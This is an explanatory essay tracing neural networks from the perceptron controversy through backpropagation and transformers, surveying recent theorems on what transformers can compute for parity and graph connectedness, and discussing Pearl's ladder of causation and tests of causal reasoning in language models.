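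Papert's main example was XOR. A network trained by Rumelhart's group needed 2,232 training cycles to learn it, or 558 for each of the four possible inputs. Learning to respond only to (1, 0), or only to (0, 1), would have been much easier. The extra difficulty came from combining the two tasks in one network. Papert and Minsky had proved that for perceptrons this extra difficulty can be arbitrarily large. Papert thought people should assume that newer networks had the same problem until somebody proved otherwise.

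The symmetry network gives some support to this worry. With 40 inputs instead of six, the same solution would need its largest weight to be 2¹⁹, or 524,288, times its smallest. But a network with two hidden units for each mirror-image pair could detect symmetry with small weights. One of the two turns on if only the left input is 1, the other if only the right input is 1, and the output unit signals symmetry if all the hidden units are off. Weights that grow exponentially in one design can stay small in a larger one, so a theorem about perceptrons was a poor basis for a presumption about networks in general.

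The complaint about toy problems was harder to answer. In a survey of learning procedures, Hinton (1989) conceded that they worked well on small tasks and said the next challenge was to make them work on larger ones. Experiments of increasing size could have settled it, but in 1988 hardly anybody had done them.

Papert also denied that faster computers explained the revival, since the famous demonstrations all ran on small machines and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He was probably right about those demonstrations, but his argument doesn't apply to larger networks. In a comment on Yuxi Liu's essay *The Perceptron Controversy*, a reader points out that for decades the high price of silicon favoured small serial programs, which reuse the same few circuits.

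### What happened when the networks grew

Bell Labs gave neural networks their first prominent practical success. From the mid-1980s its researchers trained networks on handwritten ZIP codes from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 the company NCR built the technology into its cheque-reading machines. The technology, whose creators included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, used convolutional networks, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the image and the same weights apply to every patch. A network that learns to detect a stroke in one corner can therefore detect it anywhere in the image, and it has far fewer weights to learn.

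Despite this success, neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s, as Haigh recounts in *Communications of the ACM*. Bottou (2017), who wrote the foreword to a later reissue of *Perceptrons*, recalls that research on them "died again" and returned two decades later as deep learning. In 2000, a well-informed observer could reasonably have thought Minsky and Papert were right about scale.

Simply adding layers to a network of the 1986 kind did not work well, partly because of the smooth units that had made training possible. The slope of a logistic unit is never more than 0.25, and backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a slope at every layer. If the weights are around 1, ten layers can shrink the signal by a factor of 4¹⁰, which is more than a million, so the early layers learn almost nothing.

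Speech recognition improved first. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students spent a few months applying neural networks to it at Microsoft, and matched a system that the company had been developing for over a decade. In 2012 AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. It had about 60 million weights, compared with about 60,000 in one of the best-known Bell Labs networks, and it learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Each entry could make five guesses per test photograph, chosen from 1,000 categories. AlexNet's guesses left out the right category about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. It ran on graphics processors, cheap chips that do many calculations at once. Most of its units output zero when the sum of their weighted inputs was negative, and the sum itself when it was positive. The slope of this function is 1 for positive sums, so the error signal shrinks much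 less as it passes back through the layers.

Language models took this much further. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, nearly 3,000 times as many as AlexNet.

Liu considers Minsky and Papert's prediction thoroughly refuted. He attributes the decline of neural networks in the 1960s to technical limits on their size, and credits backpropagation with removing those limits. The record supports Liu on the main question, since networks trained by backpropagation did work at realistic sizes in vision, speech and language. Papert also expected the revival of neural networks to matter less for its own ideas than for drawing attention to the problems it avoided, and that prediction turned out even worse.

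Liu's verdict needs two qualifications. Backpropagation removed the limits only with better units, much more data and much faster chips, which took about another 25 years to arrive. And some tasks of the kind Minsky and Papert studied do scale badly. For example, gradient descent has great difficulty learning from examples whether an unknown subset of a long string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Getting most of the subset right is no better than guessing, so the gradient offers almost no guidance. Minsky and Papert were wrong to expect most useful tasks to be like this.

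### From word counts to language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

The chain rule of probability holds for any sequence, so it contains no assumptions about language. Models differ in how they estimate the factors.

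An n-gram model gets them by counting. It assumes that only the last n − 1 words matter, so a three-gram model looks at the last two. If "the dog" appears 400 times in a collection of text and "barked" follows it 20 times, the model gives P(barked | the dog) = 20/400 = 0.05. IBM's speech recognisers relied on counts like these. Suppose the model also gives "the" a probability of 0.1 as a first word, and "dog" a probability of 0.02 after "the". The probability of "the dog barked" is then

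0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001.

The usual training loss for a language model is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next:

L = −(1/n) × ∑ᵢ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁).

For this example the three terms are 2.30, 3.91 and 3.00, so the loss is about 3.07. If training doubles the probability of "barked" to 0.1, the loss falls to about 2.84. Minimising the loss means making the training text as probable as possible, and statisticians were fitting models by that principle long before neural networks. Backpropagation handles this loss as easily as the squared error. It starts from the score that the network gives each word before turning the scores into probabilities. The rate for the correct word's score is that word's probability minus 1, which for "barked" is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95. The rate for every other word's score is that word's probability.

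Counting becomes unreliable as the context gets longer. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words there are 125 billion possible three-word sequences, and most never occur in any collection of text. If "the hound barked" is one of them, a plain count gives it a probability of zero, even if "the dog barked" is common. In 2003 Bengio and his colleagues published a neural network that avoided this problem in much the same way as the family-tree network. It learned a short list of numbers for each word, and words used in similar ways ended up with similar lists, so what it learned about "dog" also applied to "hound".

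The product formula also describes a Bayesian network in which every earlier word is a parent of every later one. Pearl reduced the number of probabilities needed by leaving out arrows, and an n-gram model does the same by ignoring all but the most recent words. A modern language model can keep all the arrows within the stretch of text it reads. It avoids impossibly large tables by calculating each entry when needed, using the same set of weights for every context. But unlike the probabilities in Pearl's networks, these weights have no meaning that an expert could check.

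The transformer made this practical for long texts. It turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers, often dozens, then revises. Each layer contains attention heads, units through which one position in the text draws on others. For each position, a head computes three more lists, called a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query at the current position with the keys there and at all earlier positions, gives each of those positions a weight proportional to e^(q·k/√d), where d is the number of entries in the query, and adds up the values using those weights. In "the dogs that chased the cat barked", a head at "barked" might give most of its weight to "dogs". A small network with a hidden layer then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text. During training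 it can process all the positions in a text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. When it writes, it produces one piece at a time, each with the same fixed number of layers. Chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, lets it take more steps because it can use what it has already written, much as the serial program for parity looks up its current answer before moving to the next point.

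In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh compares language models to the hidden Markov models of the 1980s, because both use huge amounts of text to choose a plausible next word. They share that task and a measure of success, but their mechanisms have very little in common. The old models looked up a count for a word or two of context, while a transformer performs billions of calculations on everything it has read so far. Haigh also thinks that building text one word at a time makes new ideas and insights unlikely. That doesn't follow, because a mathematician also writes a proof one symbol at a time, and the quality of the proof depends on the work that goes into choosing each symbol.

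### A single programme or a brand?

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, argued that the same pattern had recurred throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into programs, which helps for a while, but general methods that can use ever more computing power, mainly search and learning, do much better in the end. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. On this reading, AI has been one continuing programme, and many of its old failures were due to insufficient scale.

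The history of backpropagation fits Sutton's argument quite well. AlexNet still used the 1986 method, with far more data and computing power. Chess also supports Sutton against Papert, who warned in 1988 that neural networks, like programs based on brute-force search, "scale very badly". In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which searched about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

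But computing power only helps a method that can use it. A Mark I running a billion times faster would still have had no way to train its association units, and no amount of data would let a perceptron of order 1 compute XOR. People had to invent convolution, units with a steeper slope, and attention. Convolution even builds in the human knowledge that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton can answer that these ideas, unlike a linguist's rules, are general and get better with scale. That is true, but it is much easier to tell which ideas were general enough after seeing which ones succeeded.

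Haigh reads the same history very differently. He describes AI as a brand applied since 1955 to a "rotating cast of technologies" that are only loosely connected. On his page about the *AI History Project*, he writes that there has been "very little technical continuity" in what it has covered. His *Communications* article compares the AI of the twentieth century with that of the twenty-first. Both needed the fastest computers and attracted enormous hype. The older AI was mostly symbolic, used rules written by people and was rarely used outside the laboratory. The newer AI is connectionist, learns from masses of data and is widely used.

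How researchers organised themselves supports Haigh's argument. Neural-network specialists founded their own conference in 1987, and by the 2010s it was much larger than the main American AI conference. When the chair of Europe's leading AI conference invited machine-learning researchers onto its programme committee in 2011, few were interested. Haigh thinks machine-learning researchers later adopted the name "artificial intelligence" because the public knew it from films and novels.

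Haigh himself qualifies the thesis, remembering from his own training that AI was also an established part of computer science from the 1960s to the 1980s, with its own courses, journals and textbooks. Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, an excerpt from a book about the AI industry, accepts that people have long abused the term but argues that it now means much more than it used to. This is plausible because today's systems are more general. XCON could only configure computers, while a single language model can translate, write programs and answer questions about medicine.

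Haigh is right that the name "AI" is a poor guide to what has continued. The strongest technical continuity runs from the perceptron and the adaline through backpropagation to the transformer, and from IBM's word statistics to the training loss. For much of that time, the people doing this work didn't call it AI, while the rule-based programs that were called AI contributed little to how a language model works. Sutton's idea of a single programme fairly describes machine learning, but it is misleading when it includes everything that anyone has called AI.

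This affects which lessons from the past apply now. A neural network has no hand-written rules to maintain, so what happened to expert systems is a poor guide to its costs. Murray's tests of the Mark I are more relevant, although that machine was far more primitive than current systems. It learned to respond to X's but responded to many other letters too. Like the Mark I, a language model learns from examples and can go wrong on cases that those examples didn't settle.

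## Do limits of this kind apply to today's models?

Minsky and Papert's theorems don't directly cover transformers, which are not perceptrons. But theorists still test transformers on parity and connectedness, and in 2025 and 2026 they proved new results about both. As in 1969, most of these results concern whether any setting of the weights would solve the problem. Whether training would find those weights and whether a deployed system needs them are separate questions. A deployed system may be able to write out intermediate steps or run a program instead of answering in a single pass through its layers.

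### One layer cannot compute parity

The sensitivity of a yes/no question at a given input is the number of bits that would change the right answer if flipped one at a time. For parity, it always equals the total number of bits, because every flip changes the answer. For majority (whether more than half of the bits are 1), it is usually zero, because a single flip can't overturn the majority in most inputs. With 101 bits, the average sensitivity over all inputs is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority.

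*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that if a one-layer transformer can answer a question for inputs of every length n, the question's average sensitivity grows no faster than √n, ignoring factors of log n. Parity's average sensitivity is n, so no one-layer transformer can compute parity for inputs of every length. The proof holds for any fixed number of attention heads, weights of any size and perfectly precise arithmetic.

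The argument reduces the transformer to perceptrons. An attention head outputs a weighted average, which is one sum divided by another. In a single layer, each term in these sums depends on only one input bit besides the bit at the final position, where the transformer gives its answer. The rest of the transformer has a fixed size. Kozachinskiy and colleagues used a theorem from logic to show that the answer therefore depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the input bits, each of a fixed degree. A perceptron of order k computes the sign of a polynomial of degree k, so a one-layer transformer can do no more than a fixed number of perceptrons of fixed order whose answers feed into a fixed rule. A theorem from 2014 limits the average sensitivity of each of these perceptrons to about √n, so a fixed number of them together cannot reach an average sensitivity of n.

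The obstacle disappears with two layers. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a two-layer transformer that computes parity, but each position in it needed the length of the whole input, which is unavailable to most positions in a language model. Kozachinskiy and colleagues removed this and other unrealistic assumptions with a four-layer transformer. It uses ordinary attention and still computes parity when each position can draw only on earlier ones, as in a language model.

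The transformer replaces counting with a lookup. If the input contains 37 ones, the final position gives nearly all its attention to position 37 and retrieves a number stored there, which is 1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. Making the attention sharp enough to tell position 37 from its neighbours is difficult, so the transformer marks positions with some very large numbers, including the tenth power of the position, which is 10³⁰ at position 1,000. The weights in Minsky and Papert's perceptron with masks would be far larger, exceeding 10³⁰⁰ for 1,000 points.

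People had already drawn too broad a conclusion from an earlier theorem. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that no transformer of fixed depth can compute parity if each head attends to only one position. This seemed to explain why real transformers did badly on parity, but their heads can attend to many positions at once. Two years later, Chiang and Cholak's transformer used that ability to compute parity.

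### How many attention heads parity needs

*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) proves an exact limit for an even simpler machine, a single attention layer without the small feed-forward network that normally follows it. With k heads, the layer can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1 bits. Longer lists of numbers at each position and more precise arithmetic do not raise this limit.

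To see why k heads fail on k + 1 bits, suppose that they succeed.

1. Head j contributes a fraction sⱼ/dⱼ. Its numerator and denominator are both sums in which each term depends on at most one input bit, and the denominator is always positive. The layer answers "odd" if the fractions add up to a negative number and "even" otherwise.
2. Multiplying this total by all the denominators doesn't change its sign. It gives a sum of products, F. With two heads, for example, F = s₁d₂ + s₂d₁. With k heads, each product has k factors. Once you multiply out the brackets, each factor depends on at most one bit, so every product ignores at least one of the k + 1 bits.
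3. Take any one of these products and pair up the inputs that differ only in a bit that it ignores. The product has the same value for both inputs in a pair, but one input is odd and the other is even. So the product has the same total over all odd inputs as over all even ones. This is true of every product, and therefore of F.
4. If the layer computes parity, F is negative for every odd input and zero or positive for every even one. The two totals then cannot be equal, which contradicts step 3.

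With one head and two bits, the problem is XOR, which a perceptron of order 1 can't compute either. Step 3 uses the same pairing argument that shows a perceptron can't compute parity if every detector ignores some point. The perceptron is limited by how many points each detector may read. An attention head reads the entire input, but it takes in each bit separately and adds up the results, so it can't respond to a combination of bits.

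F is a polynomial of degree at most k in the input bits, so a perceptron of order k can compute anything that a layer of this kind with k heads can. Minsky and Papert proved that parity on n points has order n, so the layer needs at least n heads to compute parity. Their theorem about connectedness similarly implies that no fixed number of heads in such a layer can recognise connected figures on grids of every size.

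To show that k heads are enough for k bits, Rajaraman and colleagues gave head j the denominator c + j, where c is the number of ones, and chose the numerators to make the total switch sign each time c goes up by one. With two heads, this total works:

(4c + 19)/(c + 1) − 35/(c + 2).

The sum of fractions equals 1.5 when c = 0, about −0.17 when c = 1 and 0.25 when c = 2. Minsky and Papert's proof required a polynomial that changes sign n times as the count rises, and this sum changes sign in the same way.

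Restoring the feed-forward network changes the number of heads needed. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) describes a transformer in which one head averages the bits and a feed-forward network with about four hidden units per bit computes the parity from the average. This resembles Minsky and Papert's layered machine for parity, which needed about as many hidden units as points. The construction is consistent with the one-layer theorem because the feed-forward network has to grow with the input.

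So no current language model fails at parity because of these theorems. Such models often have dozens of layers, and two are enough.

### Connectedness and the number of layers

Theorists usually study connectedness by asking whether a path joins two given points in a graph. The argument that transformers of fixed depth cannot answer this question relies on two classes of problems.

TC⁰ contains the yes/no problems, such as parity, that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. These circuits use simple gates, including ones that take a majority vote, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. LOGSPACE contains the problems that a serial program can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Minsky and Papert's program for figures on a grid needs only about that much memory.

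According to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers in a single pass and its arithmetic has realistic precision. Graph connectedness is in LOGSPACE, and every other problem in that class translates easily into it. If such a transformer could solve it for graphs of every size, all of LOGSPACE would therefore lie inside TC⁰. Most theorists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

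A transformer whose depth grows slowly with the size of the graph can solve the problem. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) describe one that repeatedly doubles the length of the paths it can find. It starts by recording which pairs of points have a direct link. Once it has found every pair joined by a path of at most 8 steps, it can find every pair joined by a path of at most 16 by checking for a midpoint within 8 steps of both points. Ten rounds of doubling cover every possible path among 1,024 points.

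Each round takes two layers, and the rest of the work takes 18. Allowing for rounding, a transformer with d layers can handle any graph with up to

2^((d − 20)/2)

points. That is 1,024 points for 40 layers and about a million for 60.

The construction also needs an enormous input, so these numbers alone don't show that the limit on depth is unimportant. For n points, it uses n² tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) to list which pairs are linked, and another n³ blank tokens as working space. With 1,024 points, that is more than a billion blank tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of how much a real model can read at once. That is enough for only 63 points, for which 30 layers suffice. The input therefore reaches its limit long before the depth does. A better construction might need much less space, since Merrill and Sabharwal did not prove that n³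 blank tokens are necessary.

Widening a transformer is a poor substitute for adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows as a power of the input length.

They also trained transformers on a related task, keeping track of five objects through a long series of shuffles. They used 100 million training sequences and measured how many shuffles each model could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that number took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 that their theory requires. Doubling the width instead added only about seven shuffles. In this experiment, the trained models' solutions were about as efficient as the ones in the proofs.

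### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The parity results follow from the definition of the machine alone. The claim that fixed depth is not enough for connectedness depends on the unproven assumption that LOGSPACE is larger than TC⁰. In October 2026, another widely used assumption about what computers cannot do turned out to be false.

The assumption concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle of the kind that Cooper turned into Bayesian networks. The task is to determine whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that a list of conditions is satisfied, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that every method takes exponential time in the worst case, meaning at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above zero. Researchers proved that if it is true, many other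 problems have no fast solution.

OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* A day later, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented a method found by an internal Claude model. It solves 3-SAT in 2^(o(n)) steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent grew like √n, for example, a puzzle with 10,000 variables would take 2^100 steps instead of 2^(10,000), which is far fewer but still too many to be practical. The method also counts the solutions, and Anthropic's proof has a version in the proof-checking language Lean. The refutation does not show that P = NP, which would require a much faster method.

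A proof that some problem is hard if the hypothesis is true remains valid, but it no longer gives any reason to think the problem is hard. The problem may still be hard for other reasons.

The refutation does not settle the conjecture behind the connectedness limit. The refuted hypothesis was about how long it takes to solve 3-SAT, a very hard problem. An ordinary program can already decide connectedness quickly, and the open question is whether a fixed number of parallel layers could do it. A faster way to solve 3-SAT doesn't show that they could. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the question as open. They noted that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains all of PTIME, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, which includes all of LOGSPACE.

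If TC⁰ and LOGSPACE were equal, some fixed number of layers would be enough for graphs of every size, as long as the transformer's width could grow with the graph. The failure of one popular conjecture is only weak evidence against another, but it is a good reason to state the assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than LOGSPACE. Under that assumption, "transformers cannot decide connectedness" means that they cannot do so for graphs of unlimited size in a single pass through a fixed number of layers.

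### What chain of thought adds

All these limits apply to a single pass. With chain of thought, a model makes one pass for each token it writes, so it can compute parity by writing "odd" or "even" after each bit. Each pass then only has to combine the previous answer with one new bit, which is the XOR problem.

The gain depends on how many steps the model may write. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, a transformer with realistic precision still can't solve anything outside TC⁰. If the number of steps can grow as any power of the input length, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems in PTIME. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves back and forth along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer writes down each move. To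 work out which symbol the machine is reading, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's current location, finds the last time the machine was there and looks up what it wrote.

For graphs, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studied depth-first search, a more natural procedure. The model moves from point to point along the links, never enters a point twice and backs up when it reaches a dead end. Ma and Sojoudi proved that two layers can choose every move correctly, with a size (heads times width times precision) that grows only slightly faster than the number of points. A single layer could do it only if its size grew with the square of the number of points. Extra layers let the model look further ahead before it chooses a move, reaching 129 steps with ten layers.

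Writing out the search also takes much less computation than doing everything in one pass. A search of 1,024 points enters and leaves each point after the first at most once, so it takes at most 2,046 moves, compared with more than a billion blank tokens in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction.

But one wrong move can spoil a long search. If each move had a 99.9% chance of being right and the model never corrected its mistakes, it would complete 2,046 moves without an error only about 13% of the time. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming weights that make every step correct.

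### Whether training finds the weights

Transformers trained on parity tend to fail even when suitable weights exist. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) offer the explanation that those weights are rare. They proved that, once inputs are long enough, almost every transformer with weights chosen at random within fixed bounds has some input for which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Flipping any bit always changes parity, so the weights that compute it for long inputs take up zero volume in the space of all possible weights, and a random starting point will almost certainly miss them.

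The theorem applies to models that rescale their numbers after each layer and answer with a minimum level of confidence. Kozachinskiy and colleagues' four-layer transformer does not rescale its numbers this way, so the two results do not conflict.

But zero volume is not a sufficient explanation. The same theorem covers the question "what is the first bit?", because flipping the first bit always changes the answer. Yet Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learn to answer it for inputs of moderate length. The transformers also learned majority but not parity. Average sensitivity fits these results better, since it is 1 for the first bit, roughly √n for majority and n for parity. The theorem also describes random weights, which training is meant to move away from, so the experiments are stronger evidence about training.

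Chain of thought seems to make parity easier to learn as well as to compute. Lintilhac and Shaikh derived an upper limit on how much worse a trained transformer does on new inputs than on its training examples. For parity, this limit grows exponentially with input length if the model answers in one pass, but only linearly if it writes out its steps. A very high upper limit doesn't prove that learning will fail, and the calculation assumes that training finds a solution that small changes to the weights hardly affect. But it makes sense that writing out the steps would help, because each step depends on only two bits.

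The best evidence about connectedness comes from Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points, in which each pair had an 8% chance of a direct link. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs, but on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, they almost never got every pair of points right.

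The models failed even though they had enough layers. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle paths of up to 3^L steps, and that it can't handle longer ones if its weights are never negative. Two layers are therefore enough for a ten-point chain, which is nine steps long. But the models had learned a shortcut based on how many links each point has. The shortcut works well in a random graph, where two points with many links are usually connected, but it can fail badly on a graph with two separate parts.

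The training data encouraged this shortcut. Some of the random graphs contained paths of more than nine steps, which two layers could not trace, and on those graphs guessing from the number of links reduced the error. When Ye and colleagues removed those graphs from the training data, the models learned to handle the two chains. The data could also be too easy. A one-layer model can follow paths of three steps, but it did not learn to when trained only on paths of up to two.

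A score on familiar graphs therefore could not show whether a model had learned to trace paths or count links. Minsky and Papert's theorems couldn't have revealed this problem, because they were about whether suitable weights exist, and here such weights did exist.

Ma and Sojoudi have a more positive result. They proved that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search through training and apply it to graphs it has never seen. Their proof assumes an idealised version of gradient descent and specially chosen training examples that write out every move of the search, so it doesn't show that ordinary training on text would teach a model the same method.

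### What a deployed system has to do

A language model that can run code can compute parity or connectedness more easily by writing a short serial program for an ordinary computer to run. The model then only has to recognise the problem, write a correct program and copy the input accurately; its weights don't have to compute the answer. Even without code, most modern language models write out intermediate steps, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note.

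The limits on a single pass still matter when a model can't write out intermediate steps. A company might use a transformer to label millions of messages with one token each, because longer outputs would cost too much. Chain of thought is also made up of single passes, so each step has to be simple enough for one pass. A model that writes "these two stations are connected" without tracing the route has tried to solve the whole problem in one pass, and if the network of stations is large enough, it may be relying on a shortcut like the one Ye and colleagues found.

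## Was Pearl right that fitting data cannot yield knowledge of causes?

The theorems about parity and connectedness limit what a machine can compute. Pearl has argued that there is also a limit on what a machine can learn from data, which faster computers or better network designs would not remove. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he described the achievements of deep learning as "just fitting a curve to data". In his view, a network trained on examples learns which things occur together but not what causes what.

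Pearl was impressed, and told Quanta he had not expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. But in a newspaper article that May, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) wrote that a machine-learning program could not work out whether the rooster's crow causes the sunrise or the reverse, however much data it had. (Dana Mackenzie is a science writer who co-wrote Pearl's popular book *The Book of Why*.) In a technical paper, Pearl (2018) named seven tasks "beyond reach of associational learning systems". He told Quanta it was a mathematical fact, not an opinion, that associations are not enough. Part of this criticism is mathematics, but part was a prediction about what machines would be able to do.

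### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

Pearl divides questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The first level, seeing, covers what one observation implies about another, such as how likely a storm is when the barometer is falling. The second, doing, covers what would happen if you intervened, such as whether a storm would follow if you pushed the needle down yourself. The third, imagining, covers what would have happened if something had been different in a case whose outcome you already know, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it.

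Pearl writes P(Y | X = 1) for the chance of Y when you see that X is 1, and P(Y | do(X = 1)) for the chance of Y when you set X to 1. To calculate the second probability, you remove whatever normally determines X, fix X at 1 and leave every other mechanism unchanged.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses an imaginary hospital to show how much the answers can differ. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors can't see resistance, but 95% of resistant patients have high blood pressure and none of the others do. The doctors prescribe the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest.

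| Question | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing: how did patients fare under their doctors' decisions? | 74% | 32% |
| Doing: what if everyone got the drug, or nobody did? | 25% | 40% |

The hospital's records make the drug look excellent because most of the patients who get it are resistant, but giving it to everyone would do great harm. For the third level, Bareinboim and colleagues calculate that only about 2% of the patients who died without the drug would have lived with it, while about 89% of those who survived without it would have died with it.

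### One set of data, several possible causes

A smaller example shows why no amount of data of the first kind can answer questions of the second. Suppose X and Y are both 1 in 45% of cases, both 0 in 45%, only X is 1 in 5%, and only Y is 1 in 5%.

At least three mechanisms would produce exactly these figures:

- A coin toss decides X, and Y copies X nine times out of ten. Setting X to 1 then makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.9.
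- A coin toss decides Y, and X copies Y nine times out of ten. Setting X to 1 does nothing to Y, so the probability stays at 0.5.
- A hidden coin toss decides both, with Y differing from it one time in ten. Again, setting X leaves Y at 0.5.

A network trained to predict Y from X would learn in all three cases that Y is 1 with probability 0.9 when X is 1. A billion more observations would make that estimate more precise without favouring any of the mechanisms. Fitting a Bayesian network wouldn't distinguish them either. An arrow in either direction fits the same joint distribution, since P(X)P(Y | X) equals P(Y)P(X | Y), so someone has to know that the arrows run from causes to effects.

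The data can even hide an effect completely. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a case in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, although three quarters would recover if everyone were treated. A quarter of the patients would recover only with treatment, and none of them gets it.

Experiments leave some questions open too. Suppose that in a randomised trial, half the patients recover in both the treated and untreated groups. The treatment might do nothing, or half the patients might recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated. The trial would give the same result either way. But a patient who took the treatment and died would have died without it in the first case, and would have lived without it in the second.

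### What the theorem assumes

Bareinboim and colleagues generalized these examples in the causal hierarchy theorem. It concerns structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of some of the others and of random background factors. They proved that in these models, answers at one level almost never determine all the answers at the level above.

The "almost" is unnecessary for seeing and doing. If variables in a model are related, Bareinboim and colleagues build a second model in which a single hidden factor determines every variable directly. The new model produces exactly the same observational data, but intervening on one visible variable never affects another. There are exceptions for doing and imagining, such as a model in which Y always copies X, but the probability of picking one at random from any smooth distribution of models is zero.

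The proof makes the mild assumptions that there are finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. The important assumption is that the learner has only the lower-level data and no other information about the mechanisms. Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote that the theorem is not a general impossibility result, because a little causal knowledge can be enough to draw higher-level conclusions from lower-level data.

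The same hospital records can be used to work out what would happen if everyone were given the drug, once you know how doctors decide who gets it. If they decide on blood pressure alone, apart from chance, you can compare patients who have the same blood pressure. Among those with high blood pressure, about 24% of the total, everyone who took the drug survived. Among the rest, only 1.6% of those who took it survived. Weighting the two groups by size gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016, or about 25%, which is the correct survival rate if everyone is given the drug.

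The theorem also leaves out two ways in which machines now learn. First, they learn from text. A language model trained on a journal article about a randomised trial is still only seeing patterns of words, but those words report what the drug does when someone administers it. Second, machines can learn by acting. A machine that can set X to 1 twenty times and record Y should get about 18 ones if X causes Y and about 10 if it doesn't. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves place reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, on the second level.

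### Pearl's second thoughts, and the parrot objection

Pearl accepted the point about text after he tried ChatGPT. He told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had to "reconsider" his proof because he had not allowed for training text that contained causal information. He said the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore" when the data is text.

Pearl had tested ChatGPT on a puzzle from *The Book of Why*. A captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire? ChatGPT began by warning that it is dangerous to shoot people. After more prompting, it explained that the second shot would have killed the prisoner anyway, and Pearl gave that answer an A+. But he thought ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. He predicted that you would have to prompt it from scratch again for a problem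 about inoculations with the same structure.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues made a similar objection in *Causal Parrots* (2023). They argued that language models "cannot be causal" and conjectured that the models sometimes seem to be because causal facts leave correlations in text. For example, people write that storms make barometers fall far more often than they write the reverse, so a model that learns which words go together can repeat the fact without understanding it. In their experiments, the models of the time were poor even at repeating causal facts.

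A model that correctly answers a question about storms and barometers may well be reciting. Reciting is a poor explanation for a correct answer to a problem with invented variables and new numbers, since nobody has written that answer down. The model may have learned the method for such problems from textbooks, as students do. So the useful tests are those in which remembering the facts doesn't help.

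### Tests of causal reasoning in language models

Three tests from 2023 differed in this respect. Emre Kıcıman and his colleagues gave models the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one affects the other. The models did better than earlier algorithms that worked from measurements. But the algorithms didn't have the names, and you would expect a model that only repeats what it has read to do well with them.

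Corr2Cause replaced the names with letters. In a typical problem, A and B might each be correlated with C but not with each other. If there are no hidden causes and no coincidences, A and B must both cause C. The models of the time did little better than guessing.

CLadder, by Zhijing Jin and her colleagues, has about 10,000 problems covering all three of Pearl's levels. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a program computes the correct yes-or-no answer from a causal diagram and probabilities, and a template turns the problem into a short story. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that even the best models made systematic errors on questions about the upper two levels, doing and imagining.

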